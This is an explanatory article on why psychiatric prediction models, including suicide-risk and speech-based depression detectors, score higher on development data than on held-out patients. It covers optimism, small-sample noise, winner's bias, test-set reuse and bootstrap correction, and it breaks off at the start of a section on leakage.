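# Why mental-health prediction models score differently on development data and on held-out patients

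## What these models predict and how their performance is tested

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a person to calculate a number, usually the probability that the person has a disorder, will develop one, will improve on a drug, or will attempt suicide. Salazar de Pablo, Studerus and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, counted 584 psychiatric prediction studies. Only 88 had tested a model properly, 61 on patients from the sample used to build it and 27 on patients from elsewhere.

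Testing on held-out patients matters because these models tend to score better on the data used to build them. Models of antipsychotic response in schizophrenia, for example, have predicted well within the trial that supplied their data but no better than chance in other trials. In other cases the drop is small, and sometimes the score rises. To interpret a particular result, a reader needs to know where the outcome data came from, which patients the researchers tested the model on, and what the performance score measures.

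### Four kinds of model, and their labels

The largest models use health records. In *Predicting and differentiating accidental and self-harm drug poisonings using health records data*, Simon, Wellman and colleagues (2026) used data from 19.1 million outpatient visits in four US health systems to predict whether a self-harm drug poisoning would follow within 90 days. Such a poisoning followed 0.27% of visits. Their model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its approximately 2,500 candidate predictors cover the five years before the visit and include diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays.

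Other models use recorded interviews. In DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection, 189 people talk for 7 to 35 minutes to "Ellie", an on-screen interviewer controlled by a researcher in another room. In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley (2020) trained neural networks to tell from the sound alone which speakers were depressed.

Models of treatment response are rarer, making up 12 of the 88 in the review by Salazar de Pablo and colleagues. One uses clinical and social data on people with a first episode of psychosis to predict how well they will function 4 and 52 weeks after starting an antipsychotic. Clinical trials suit this work because every participant gets a known treatment and scheduled follow-up. A last group of models estimates mood from sleep, movement or phone use, as recorded by phones and wearables. The outcome is typically the person's own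 mood rating. One person may supply weeks of daily ratings, so a data set with thousands of rows can contain only a few dozen people.

A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called its label, which is always a stand-in for what a clinician cares about. In DAIC-WOZ, the label comes from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight items that each score 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as depressed, so a person who scores 9 and a person who scores 10 get opposite labels. Health-record models mostly rely on diagnosis codes, which are fairly accurate but contain some errors. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomised trial, cites a positive predictive value of 0.85 for suicide-attempt codes, meaning that about 15 in every 100 coded attempts were not suicide attempts. An outcome is also coded only if the person comes into contact with care.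 Coding changes over time too. Simon and colleagues start their data on 1 October 2015 because US health systems adopted a new code set that day.

Researchers use government records to identify deaths. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) matched 414,043 psychiatric hospital stays to the US National Death Index and found that suicide followed 629 of them within 180 days. A recorded suicide death is a much more reliable label than a medical code, but it is also far rarer.

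### What the building and the test still share

The weakest test scores a model on the same patients used to develop it. The result, called apparent performance, partly reflects chance patterns in that sample. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show this with data from 20,207 patients in a trauma trial. They fitted a model of death within 28 days using four real predictors and ten variables of pure noise. On the full data, its AUC was 0.815. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they refitted the model to small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815.

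Cross-validation prevents the most basic error, which is testing a model on the patients used to fit it. The researcher divides the sample into, say, ten groups, fits the model on nine, scores the tenth, and repeats until every group has been scored. But all ten groups come from the same clinics in the same years, and the same people assigned their labels. If the researcher tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best cross-validated score, that score also comes from the patients used to choose the model.

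A development split has the same weakness, and it is easier to see. The researcher compares versions of a model and picks settings using one fixed group of patients. DAIC-WOZ has 107 interviews for fitting, 35 for development and 47 for the final test, and the organisers of a competition kept the test labels hidden. Bailey and Plumbley tuned their learning rate on the 35 development interviews and report their results on the same 35. This isn't deceptive, but it means their results are development scores. A split like this may not even be a stronger test than cross-validation, because the score depends so heavily on a few people.

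With a random held-out test set, the researcher sets some patients aside at the start and tests only the final model on them. Simon and colleagues held out 30% of their patients and did all their tuning by cross-validation within the other 70%. Their split was subject-disjoint, meaning that all of a person's visits went into the same set. On the held-out patients, the AUC for self-harm poisoning was 0.836 after specialist mental health visits and 0.858 after primary care visits. However, both sets still came from the same four health systems and the same period, and used the same coding.

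Collins and colleagues argue against random splits. They call "independent" a misnomer for two halves of one data set, and they point out that splitting a small sample gives a worse model and a noisier test. They prefer to develop the model on the full data set and use cross-validation or the bootstrap to test it. In very large samples, they add, apparent performance is accurate anyway, so a split adds nothing. That last point holds for a regression with 14 predictors but is much less safe for a random forest with 2,500, which can fit its training data closely at almost any sample size. Collins and colleagues do acknowledge that highly complex models may need a split.

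When a model is tested on later patients, its training and test data no longer come from the same period. Yang and colleagues trained their models on discharges up to 10 August 2018 and tested them on discharges from the following day to July 2019, and their best model reached an AUC of 0.64. Between the two periods, the suicide rate in the 180 days after discharge rose from 284.5 to 361.4 per 100,000 person-years, a kind of change that a random split cannot reveal. The hospitals and the record system stayed the same. Some patients may also appear in both sets, because the 414,043 stays belong to 197,581 veterans and a split by date does not by itself keep each veteran's stays together.

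The strongest of the usual tests uses patients from another site. Yang and colleagues also tested hospitals with no patients in the training data and found a stable AUC, though all of these hospitals belong to one national veterans' service. Testing in separate organisations is more demanding. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* covers 3.7 million patients in five independent US systems. But all five used the same definition of the outcome, a set of suicide-attempt codes that clinicians had confirmed more than 70% of the time when they reviewed the records.

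### Two words with two meanings each

In machine learning, "validation" usually means tuning, and the validation set is the group on which researchers compare versions of a model. In clinical statistics, it means testing a finished model. In *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 201 papers on deep learning in medical imaging and found that the word meant only tuning in 118, only testing in 74, and both in 9. A "validation AUC" of 0.90 may therefore come from either tuning or testing, and it deserves much less trust if it was used to choose the model.

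The term "development" is also ambiguous. Clinical statisticians use "development data" to mean all the data used to build a model. In machine learning, the "development set" is often only the split used for tuning, which a statistician would count as one part of the development data.

Guidelines have tried to fix this, in different directions. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for prediction models, drop "validation data" and write "evaluation data". Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, keep "validation", ask researchers to name the exact procedure, and advise against the bare word "testing". The distinctions matter more than the labels, and five terms cover them:

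- *Development data* are all the data that go into fitting a model, tuning it or choosing between versions.
- The *development split* is the part of those data on which researchers compare versions.
- A *held-out test set* contains patients who play no part in any of this.
- *Internal validation* tests on patients from the sample that built the model, whether by random split, cross-validation or bootstrap.
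- *External validation* tests a fixed model on patients from another study, place or period.

### Ranking people and getting the risk right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which also goes by AUROC and c-statistic. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, define it for a model $f$ as

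$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(X_1) < f(X_2) \mid Y_1 = 0,\ Y_2 = 1\big),$$

the probability that a random person without the outcome ($Y_1 = 0$) gets a lower score than a random person with it ($Y_2 = 1$). In a sample this is just counting pairs, with half a point for a tie.

In an example with seven people, a model predicts risks of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.35 for the three who go on to have the outcome, and 0.65, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10 for the four who don't. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The table marks the pairs in which the person with the outcome has the higher predicted risk.

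| With the outcome | against 0.65 | against 0.40 | against 0.15 | against 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.35 | no | no | yes | yes |

Nine of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 9/12 = 0.75.

Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, and the AUC does not measure it. The seven risks add up to 3.0 expected events, and three occurred, so the predictions are right on average. Adding 0.20 to every risk keeps each pair in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.75, but the expected total rises to 4.4 events, almost 50% more than occurred. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a more extreme example from ovarian cancer. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged,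 but following the model would then mean advising against advanced surgery for the women most likely to have a malignant tumour.

A model can be miscalibrated in the spread of its predictions as well as in their average level. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. This is typical of a model that has fitted the noise in its development data.

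The remaining measures need a threshold above which the model flags a person. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who are flagged, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome who are not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, with 0.5 as chance. At a threshold of 0.5, the original risks flag two of the three people with the outcome and one of the four without, which gives a sensitivity of 0.67, a specificity of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.71. After the addition of 0.20, the model flags all three and two of the four, and balanced accuracy rises to 0.75 even though the risks are worse. Van Calster and colleagues object to measures of this type for this reason, and they saw the problem in real data when correcting the calibration of an ovarian cancer model lowered most of its summary classification scores.

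Plain accuracy, the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, is an even worse measure for rare outcomes. A rule that never flagged anyone would be right for more than 99.6% of the specialist visits in Simon and colleagues' study. Their model, with its threshold at the top 5% of risk, had a sensitivity of 0.397 and a specificity of 0.951, so its balanced accuracy was 0.67. About one in 39 flagged visits was followed by a self-harm poisoning.

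Interview studies often report macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. DepAudioNet, an audio network that Bailey and Plumbley took as their starting point, had a published F1 of 0.52 for depressed speakers and 0.70 for the others, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.61. The 0.52 is only slightly better than the 0.51 achieved by a rule that calls everyone in the development split depressed, when 12 of the 35 people are. That rule's macro-F1 is only 0.26, because its F1 for the other class is zero. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages sensitivity and positive predictive value over the classes before combining them. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two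 versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

### The gap as a sum

Let $A_D$ be the AUC that a finished model would have over the whole population behind its development data, and $A_T$ its AUC over the population behind the test set. What a study reports differs from both:

$$\text{development score} = A_D + O + L_D + e_D$$

$$\text{held-out score} = A_T + L_T + e_T$$

$O$ is optimism, the average excess that comes from fitting and choosing a model on the same patients who then score it. $L_D$ and $L_T$ are the effects of leakage, meaning information that reached the model during its building and that it would not have for a new patient. The $e$ terms are the luck of having drawn these patients and not others. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

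$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{(e_D - e_T)}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{O}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_T)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_T)}_{\text{population difference}}$$

A drop in performance between development and held-out data can come from optimism, leakage, chance or a different population, and its size alone doesn't show which. Testing on more than one held-out set helps separate these causes. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 in development, 0.78 on a random held-out set and 0.80 at a second hospital. The random set comes from the same population as the development data, so the first drop of 0.07 must come from optimism, leakage or chance. The change from 0.78 to 0.80 mostly reflects the new population and more chance. Someone who saw only 0.85 and 0.80 would underestimate the problem with the development score. Mansmann and Ön (2025) make the same distinction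 in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, with internal validation to check for overfitting and external validation to check whether a model works in other settings.

Optimism is the only term that researchers can estimate without new patients. In the bootstrap procedure that Collins and colleagues describe, researchers draw a sample with replacement from the development data, equal to it in size. They repeat every model-building step on that sample, then score the new model on both the sample and the original data. The average difference between the two scores over about 500 samples estimates $O$.

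Apparent accuracy, which is measured on the development data, cannot replace a test on new patients. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between apparent and external accuracy in 18 studies that reported both, and they suggest that editors use this figure to judge how an untested model would do elsewhere. But the correlation does not measure how much accuracy models lose. If every model lost exactly 0.15 of AUC on new patients, the correlation would be 1.

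The leakage term is the difference between how much leakage raises the development score and how much it raises the held-out score. If the same leak raises both equally, the term is zero, and a model that is useless on new patients can show no gap between the two scores.

Every term except optimism can easily be negative, and optimism can also fall slightly below zero under cross-validation, because each temporary model is trained on fewer patients than the final one. When the negative terms outweigh the rest, the held-out score is higher than the development score. This can happen if the test patients are, by chance, easier to predict, or if the test population has a wider range of severity, since very ill people are easier to tell from well people than from the moderately ill.

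## Small samples and choosing the best model on development data

Chance can produce a wide gap between a development score and a held-out score when each comes from a few dozen people, and much of the research on depression in speech uses samples of that size. Choosing the model with the best development score on so few people widens the gap, because that score is partly due to chance.

### The DAIC interviews

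DAIC-WOZ became a standard test through the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a yearly competition for research teams. In *AVEC 2016*, Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016) asked teams to decide from an interview whether the speaker's PHQ-8 total put them in the depressed group. The average total in the training and development interviews was 6.67 (standard deviation 5.75), so the cut-off of 10 was only about 0.6 standard deviations above the average.

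Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, used an extended version, E-DAIC, with 275 people: 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. The organisers kept the test labels secret and let each team submit at most five sets of test predictions, but teams could publish as many development results as they liked. A hidden human operator controlled Ellie in some of the training and development interviews, while software controlled her in all 56 test interviews.

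Keeping the test labels secret protected the test set, but it also led researchers without those labels to compare their systems on the development split, which became the convention. *Climate and Weather* (2022), for instance, reports all its depression results on the DAIC-WOZ development split, "following prior works".

Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, follow the convention but also give test scores. Their system combines what a person says with the timing of the conversation, such as how long the person takes to answer. After excluding ten faulty recordings, they had 33 people in the development split (12 depressed) and 45 in the test set (14 depressed). The system's macro-F1 was 0.804 on the development split and 0.669 on the test set.

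### How far chance can move a score

To judge a drop like that, a reader needs to know how much scores vary by luck. For the AUC there is a simple formula, which James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982. It gives the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the AUC in a sample and the AUC in the population behind it. For a true AUC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ people with the outcome and $n_0$ people without it,

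$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. $Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random people with the outcome both score higher than one random person without it. $Q_2$ approximates the probability that one random person with the outcome scores higher than two random people without it. The formula needs these terms because the pairs that make up an AUC share people. If one depressed man happens to get a low score, he can spoil all of his pairs at once.

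Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.75 on both the development and the test population. Then $A^2 = 0.5625$, $Q_1 = 0.600$ and $Q_2 = 0.643$. For the 33 people in the development split, 12 depressed and 21 not,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1875 + 11 \times 0.0375 + 20 \times 0.0804}{12 \times 21}} \approx 0.094.$$

For the 45 people in the test set, 14 depressed and 31 not, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.084. The two groups contain different people, so the standard error of the gap between their scores is $\sqrt{0.094^2 + 0.084^2} \approx 0.126$. About 95% of gaps would lie within $1.96 \times 0.126 \approx 0.25$ of zero. So a model could score 0.85 in development and 0.65 on the test set without any optimism, leakage or difference between the populations.

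The formula doesn't apply to macro-F1, but Kang and colleagues estimated intervals for their macro-F1 scores by resampling people. Those intervals are just as wide, at 0.643 to 0.935 in development and 0.509 to 0.806 on the test set.

If chance matters this much, some scores should rise, and they do. Valstar and colleagues published two simple baseline models for DAIC-WOZ. The F1 for depressed speakers fell from 0.462 to 0.410 for the audio model and rose from 0.500 to 0.583 for the video model. The published sensitivities imply that the video model found 3 of 7 depressed people in the development split and 7 of 9 in the test set. (Later descriptions count more depressed people in both groups, for reasons that are unclear.)

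Some held-out sets contain only a few people. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *HMDF-Net*, built a model to detect depression in prison inmates from their faces, voices and words. They held out 8 of their 76 inmates, 3 of them depressed. The model classified 7 of the 8 correctly, an accuracy of 87.5% with an exact 95% confidence interval from 47.3% to 99.7%. Classifying all 8 as not depressed would have given an accuracy of 62.5%, which is well inside that interval.

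Xu and colleagues note that 87.5% is very close to their cross-validated accuracy of 86.7%, and they take this as preliminary evidence that the model works on new people. The evidence is very weak because it comes from only eight people. With a sample that small, accuracy can only move in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% would still get at least seven right about a quarter of the time. One analysis has 128 held-out rows because each inmate supplied 16 recorded segments, but those rows still come from the same eight people.

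### Why events matter more than records

Models of suicidal behaviour can seem immune to this problem, because they often use millions of records. But when an outcome is rare, the precision of the AUC depends almost entirely on the number of events. As $n_0$ grows very large, the formula shrinks to

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{Q_2 - A^2}{n_1}},$$

which for a true AUC of 0.75 is about $0.28/\sqrt{n_1}$. A million records with 20 suicides give a standard error of 0.063. Two hundred people, half of whom have the outcome, give 0.034.

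Minus and colleagues used the records of about 3.1 million people, 0.92% of whom had attempted suicide. They simulated outcomes at that rate, half that rate and double that rate, in samples of 5,000 to one million. They built models in each sample and compared the cross-validated AUC with the AUC on 1.6 million new simulated records. Once a sample had about 1,000 events, the cross-validated AUC had almost no bias, and the usual confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Above that number of events, the event rate made no difference.

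A shortage of events also makes the model worse. At the 0.92% rate, a sample of 5,000 has about 46 attempts, and there were 149 predictors. Ordinary logistic regression built on samples of that size had an average AUC of 0.571 on new records. Ridge regression, which limits overfitting by shrinking the weight on each predictor, averaged 0.813. With a million records, ordinary regression did better, with an AUC of 0.855 compared with 0.839 for ridge. A poor held-out score can therefore mean that the researchers chose a method unsuited to the number of events, and that a different model would have done much better on the same data.

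Speech models need large test sets too. In *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025), Rutowski, Harati and colleagues at the company Ellipsis Health drew training and test samples of various sizes from 65,000 recorded answers with PHQ-8 labels, and ran 25 experiments for each pair of sizes. Test sets of fewer than 1,000 answers gave noisy AUCs even when the training set was large. A language-based model trained on 20,000 answers needed 1,000 test answers to keep its AUC within 2.5% of its average. Models trained on 200 or 500 answers never became that stable, even with 7,000 test answers.

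Rutowski and colleagues conclude that the smaller class should have at least 200 data points. In the DAIC-WOZ test set, as Kang and colleagues use it, the smaller class has 14. Even 200 may be too low for ordinary studies, because Rutowski and colleagues used the same development set of about 7,000 answers in every experiment. A typical development set is small and would add more noise. Their data points are also answers rather than people, and the 7,072 answers in their main test set came from 1,499 speakers.

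### Why the winner's score is too high

The calculations so far assume a single fixed model. Researchers usually compare many, and that introduces a bias on top of the noise.

Suppose a researcher scores $K$ models that are all equally good, with the same true AUC. Each model's score is that AUC plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The researcher keeps the model with the highest score, which is simply the one with the most favourable error. If the errors are roughly normal and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the winner's score is too high, on average, by

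$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K,$$

where $m_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The correlation matters because all the models face the same patients. An easy group of patients raises every score together, which doesn't help any one model to win.

With $\sigma = 0.094$, the standard error for the 33 people in the DAIC-WOZ development split, the bias looks like this:

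| Models compared | $m_K$ | Bias if errors are independent | Bias at a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 96 | 2.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

If 96 models all have a true AUC of 0.75 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the top-scoring model will score about 0.85 in development. With independent errors it would score about 0.98, although the normal approximation is poor so close to the maximum of 1. In both cases it will average 0.75 on held-out patients, because the chance errors that raised its development score don't carry over.

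Real models differ in quality, so choosing between them is worthwhile even though it inflates the score. Suppose the true AUCs of the 96 models vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03. At a correlation of 0.8, the model with the highest development score will average about 0.88 in development and 0.79 on held-out patients. Its score falls by about 0.09 but is still about 0.04 above the average model's true AUC.

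Tuning a single system has the same effect as comparing separate models. Kang and colleagues chose how much weight to give to sound, words and timing, in steps of 0.1, and a decision threshold, in steps of 0.05. They compared all 66 × 19 = 1,254 combinations on 33 people. Neighbouring combinations give nearly identical predictions, so the effective number of combinations is much smaller, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the winning development score is "mildly optimistic". The tuned weights left sound out. A version that gave words and timing equal weight had a macro-F1 of 0.738 in development and 0.650 on the test set, so tuning the weights added 0.066 in development but only 0.019 on the test set. Even with equal weights, the score fell by 0.088 between development and test, which could easily be chance.

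Even a simple model can overfit the development data if researchers chose it from many simple models. The winner of the 2016 AVEC depression task was a small decision tree that used only three interview topics for women and four for men. According to Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Topic Modeling Based Multi-modal Depression Detection*, it did much worse on the test set than on the development split, probably because it used so few features. Choosing the best of many possible trees on the development data seems at least as likely an explanation. Gong and Poellabauer list 83 topics in these interviews, which allows 91,881 different sets of three.

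### Ninety-six models on E-DAIC

In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) measured how well models' rankings on development data predict their rankings on test data. They built 96 models, one for each combination of eight sets of inputs, two ways of condensing an interview into one row of numbers, and six learning algorithms. Seven of the input sets were the possible combinations of audio, video and text. The eighth added a depression score from a large language model that had read the transcript. The algorithms ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network.

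They scored each model by five-fold cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set, and then on the 56 test people. They repeated this with three random seeds and averaged the results, which removes some of the noise of a single run.

The cross-validation and test-set rankings of the 96 models had a correlation of 0.70. The model that came first in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the model that came first on the test set had come 41st in cross-validation. The two rankings had no model in common in their top three and only one in their top five. About a quarter of all pairs of models were ordered differently in the two rankings.

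Ishikawa and Duke then resampled the 56 people in the test set 4,000 times and reranked the models each time. The official winner came first in only 32.3% of the resamples, and the 95% range for its rank was 1st to 19th.

Cross-validation is still useful. The model it ranked first finished in the top quarter of the test ranking, whereas a model picked at random would finish around the middle. Cross-validation can tell strong models from weak ones, which probably accounts for most of the 0.70, but neither it nor the test set can put the strongest few in order. A lead of one or two points of macro-F1 on E-DAIC is therefore very weak evidence that a model is the new best.

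Noise explains only part of the instability. Ishikawa and Duke caution that the official split also contains a shift between the training and test data. A model that relies on how people respond to a human-controlled Ellie could rank high in cross-validation and low on the test set, where software ran every interview, even without any noise. One fixed split can't show whether a change in rank comes from this shift or from chance.

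As an alternative, they used leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, which tests on everyone. They built a model on 274 people, scored the one left out, and repeated this for all 275. They made the remaining choices without that person's data too. With 86 depressed people and 189 others to score, the standard error for a true AUC of 0.75 drops to about 0.034.

Their best model by this method combined the interview text with the language model's score and had a macro-F1 of 0.723. It correctly classified 54 of the 86 depressed people and 155 of the 189 others. Ishikawa and Duke believe this is the highest result reported for E-DAIC under this procedure, and they note it is lower than many published scores on the official split.

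Even this figure may be slightly too high, because Ishikawa and Duke chose this set of inputs after comparing several on the same 275 people. The ranking of the candidates also depends on the measure. The language model's score alone had a higher AUC than the combined model (0.825 against 0.768) but a lower macro-F1 (0.686 against 0.723). A researcher who is free to choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore influence which model ranks best.

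### How a test set turns into a development split

If researchers use a held-out test set to make any choice about the model, its score is no longer unbiased, even if they still call it a test set.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, followed 602 depressed patients aged 15 to 24 in Guangzhou, China. Thirty of them attempted suicide within 30 days of treatment. The researchers had 102 predictors and split the patients into a training set of 421, with 21 attempts, and a test set of 181, with 9 attempts. They tuned seven algorithms by cross-validation on the training set and scored the best version of each on the test set.

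The test set was a proper one until Sun and colleagues used it to select algorithms. They kept only those with an AUC above 0.8 in both cross-validation and testing, which were a support vector machine (0.823 in cross-validation and 0.831 on the test set) and an elastic net (0.833 and 0.811). They combined the two into a final model and checked its risk groups on the same 181 test patients. Those patients were by then part of the development data, because their data had been used to choose the final model.

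With only nine attempts, a filter like this can greatly inflate the reported AUC. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, a model with a true AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of 0.096 on these test patients. It would score above 0.8 about 30% of the time, and those scores would average about 0.86. Even without selection, an AUC of 0.831 on nine attempts would have a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 1.

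The final model placed 15 test patients in a high-risk group, and 3 of them (20%) attempted suicide, compared with 6 of the other 166 (3.6%). Sun and colleagues give a risk ratio of 5.53, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 22.

They also repeated the analysis with five ways of filling in missing data and reported an average test AUC of 0.825, with an interval from 0.807 to 0.843. This narrow interval seems to reflect only the differences between the five versions, and not the uncertainty that comes from the small number of attempts, which is the same in all five.

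Sun and colleagues acknowledge the small number of events and call the model a proof of concept. However, they describe its performance as "externally validated", even though the test patients were randomly selected from the same sample as the development patients.

A research field can overfit a test set in the same way, even if every team uses it properly. Ishikawa and Duke cite a 2026 review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates for detecting depression from language came from DAIC or a data set derived from it. If teams tend to publish when they beat the previous best score on the same few dozen people, the best published score is the highest of many attempts. AVEC's five-submission rule limited each team during the competition, but not the number of teams.

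### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation gives a biased score when researchers use the same results both to choose a model and to report how good it is. Nested cross-validation avoids this by running one cross-validation inside another:

1. Divide the people into, say, five outer groups and set the first group aside.
2. Use only the other four groups to run a full cross-validation of every candidate version, and choose the best.
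3. Refit that version on all four groups.
4. Score it on the group set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer groups set aside, and combine the scores.

The second step has to include every choice that depends on the outcome, such as which predictors to keep and where to put the threshold. For example, in their leave-one-subject-out test, Ishikawa and Duke chose the threshold for the language model's score separately for each person, using only the other 274. If people have several records each, all of a person's records must go in the same group. Liao (2020), in *Comparing Internal Validation Methods for a Random Forest Prediction Model*, did this for outpatient visits by dividing up people instead of visits.

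The researcher may well choose a different version of the model in each of the five rounds, so the combined score describes the whole procedure for building a model. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the procedure once more on everyone's data.

Claims that a study used nested cross-validation need checking against its methods section. Sun and colleagues say in their discussion that they used it, but their methods describe a single ten-fold cross-validation for tuning, followed by the filter on the test set.

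### Bootstrap optimism correction

The bootstrap is an alternative that estimates optimism directly, so that researchers can subtract it from the apparent AUC. If $m_0$ is the model built on the full development data $s_0$, and $m_b$ is the model built on $s_b$, one of $B$ bootstrap samples, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corrected}} = \text{AUC}(m_0, s_0) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[\text{AUC}(m_b, s_b) - \text{AUC}(m_b, s_0)\Big].$$

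Earlier studies found that this works well for logistic regression with a few predictors in small samples. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) tried it on a random forest that predicts suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. Their development data covered 9.6 million visits to seven US health systems between 2009 and 2014, 2,318 of which preceded a suicide. They estimated the model's AUC by cross-validation and by the bootstrap. They also built a second model on a random half of the people and tested it on the other half. They then tested both models on 3.75 million visits from 2015 to 2017. The table gives the AUCs with their 95% intervals.

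| Method | Estimate from development data | Same model on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Random half held out | 0.846 (0.817–0.870) | 0.814 (0.771–0.851) |
| Cross-validation | 0.832 (0.812–0.851) | 0.811 (0.768–0.849) |
| Bootstrap correction | 0.878 (0.861–0.890) | 0.811 (0.768–0.849) |

The bootstrap estimate was 0.067 too high and the cross-validated estimate was 0.021 too high. Changes in patients and care between the two periods may explain part of both overestimates. Those changes can't explain the 0.046 gap between the estimates, because both describe the same model and use the same development data.

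The bootstrap would also have misled anyone who used the model to plan care. It predicted that the 10% of visits with the highest risk scores would include 63.2% of the visits that preceded a suicide. The figure on later visits was 53.0%, and cross-validation had predicted 50.5%. The bootstrap would also have led to a wrong choice between the models, because the model built on everyone looked clearly better than the one built on half the people (0.878 versus 0.846), but the two were equally good on later visits.

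Coley and colleagues think the reason is the last term of the formula, the score of $m_b$ on the original data. A bootstrap sample contains, on average, 63.2% of the people in the original data, so $m_b$ was built using data from most of the people in $s_0$. Its score on the original data is therefore also too high, and the difference in the brackets understates the optimism.

The optimism correction can fail badly for a model that gives everyone in its training data the highest or lowest possible score, matching their outcome, and gives everyone else a random score. The model's apparent AUC is 1, but its AUC on new patients is 0.5. When $m_b$ scores the original data, it ranks a pair of people correctly if at least one of them was in its training sample. For about $0.368^2 = 13.5\%$ of pairs, neither person was, and the ranking is random. The AUC of $m_b$ on $s_0$ is therefore about 0.93,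 so the estimated optimism is only 0.07 and the corrected AUC is 0.93. Cross-validation would give 0.5.

Logistic regression with a few predictors can't memorise people like this, which is probably why the bootstrap works for it. A random forest comes much closer to memorising them. Some descriptions of the method hide this problem. *The Differences Between Individuals Engaging in Nonsuicidal Self-Injury and Suicide Attempt* scored 100 bootstrap models on the original data and called the results "out of bag" estimates, a term that normally refers to scores on only the people whom a bootstrap sample left out.

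Coley and colleagues studied one data set and one algorithm. They did not test whether the failure came from the random forest, the rare outcome, the number of predictors or the size of the data. In an earlier thesis analyzing visits to the same seven health systems, Liao found the same problem with two versions of the correction.

The cross-validation in this study was not nested, because Coley and colleagues used the same five groups to choose the forest's settings and to estimate its AUC. This matters little here because they compared only 12 combinations of settings and, with 2,318 events, the standard error was about 0.01. By the formula for the winner's bias, choosing the best combination would have added less than 0.01 to the AUC at a correlation of 0.8. The same procedure with 12 depressed people and 96 models would add about 0.10.

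Even large data sets leave some uncertainty in the AUC. The later visits include 710 that preceded a suicide. For 710 independent events, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.01, which implies an interval of about 0.02 on either side. Coley and colleagues resampled people and found intervals twice as wide, about 0.04 on either side. One person may make several visits in the 90 days before a suicide, so the 710 visits represent fewer than 710 deaths.

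## When information about the test patients reaches the model

Repeated records from one person reduce the effective sample size, but they cause a worse problem when a random split puts some of that person's visits in the training data and the rest in the test data. The model is then tested on someone whose outcome it may already have learned. This is one form of leakage. Leakage can also come from the choice of predictors, the timing of records, an interviewer's questions, or the text used to train a language model.

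### How a leak can open a gap or hide one

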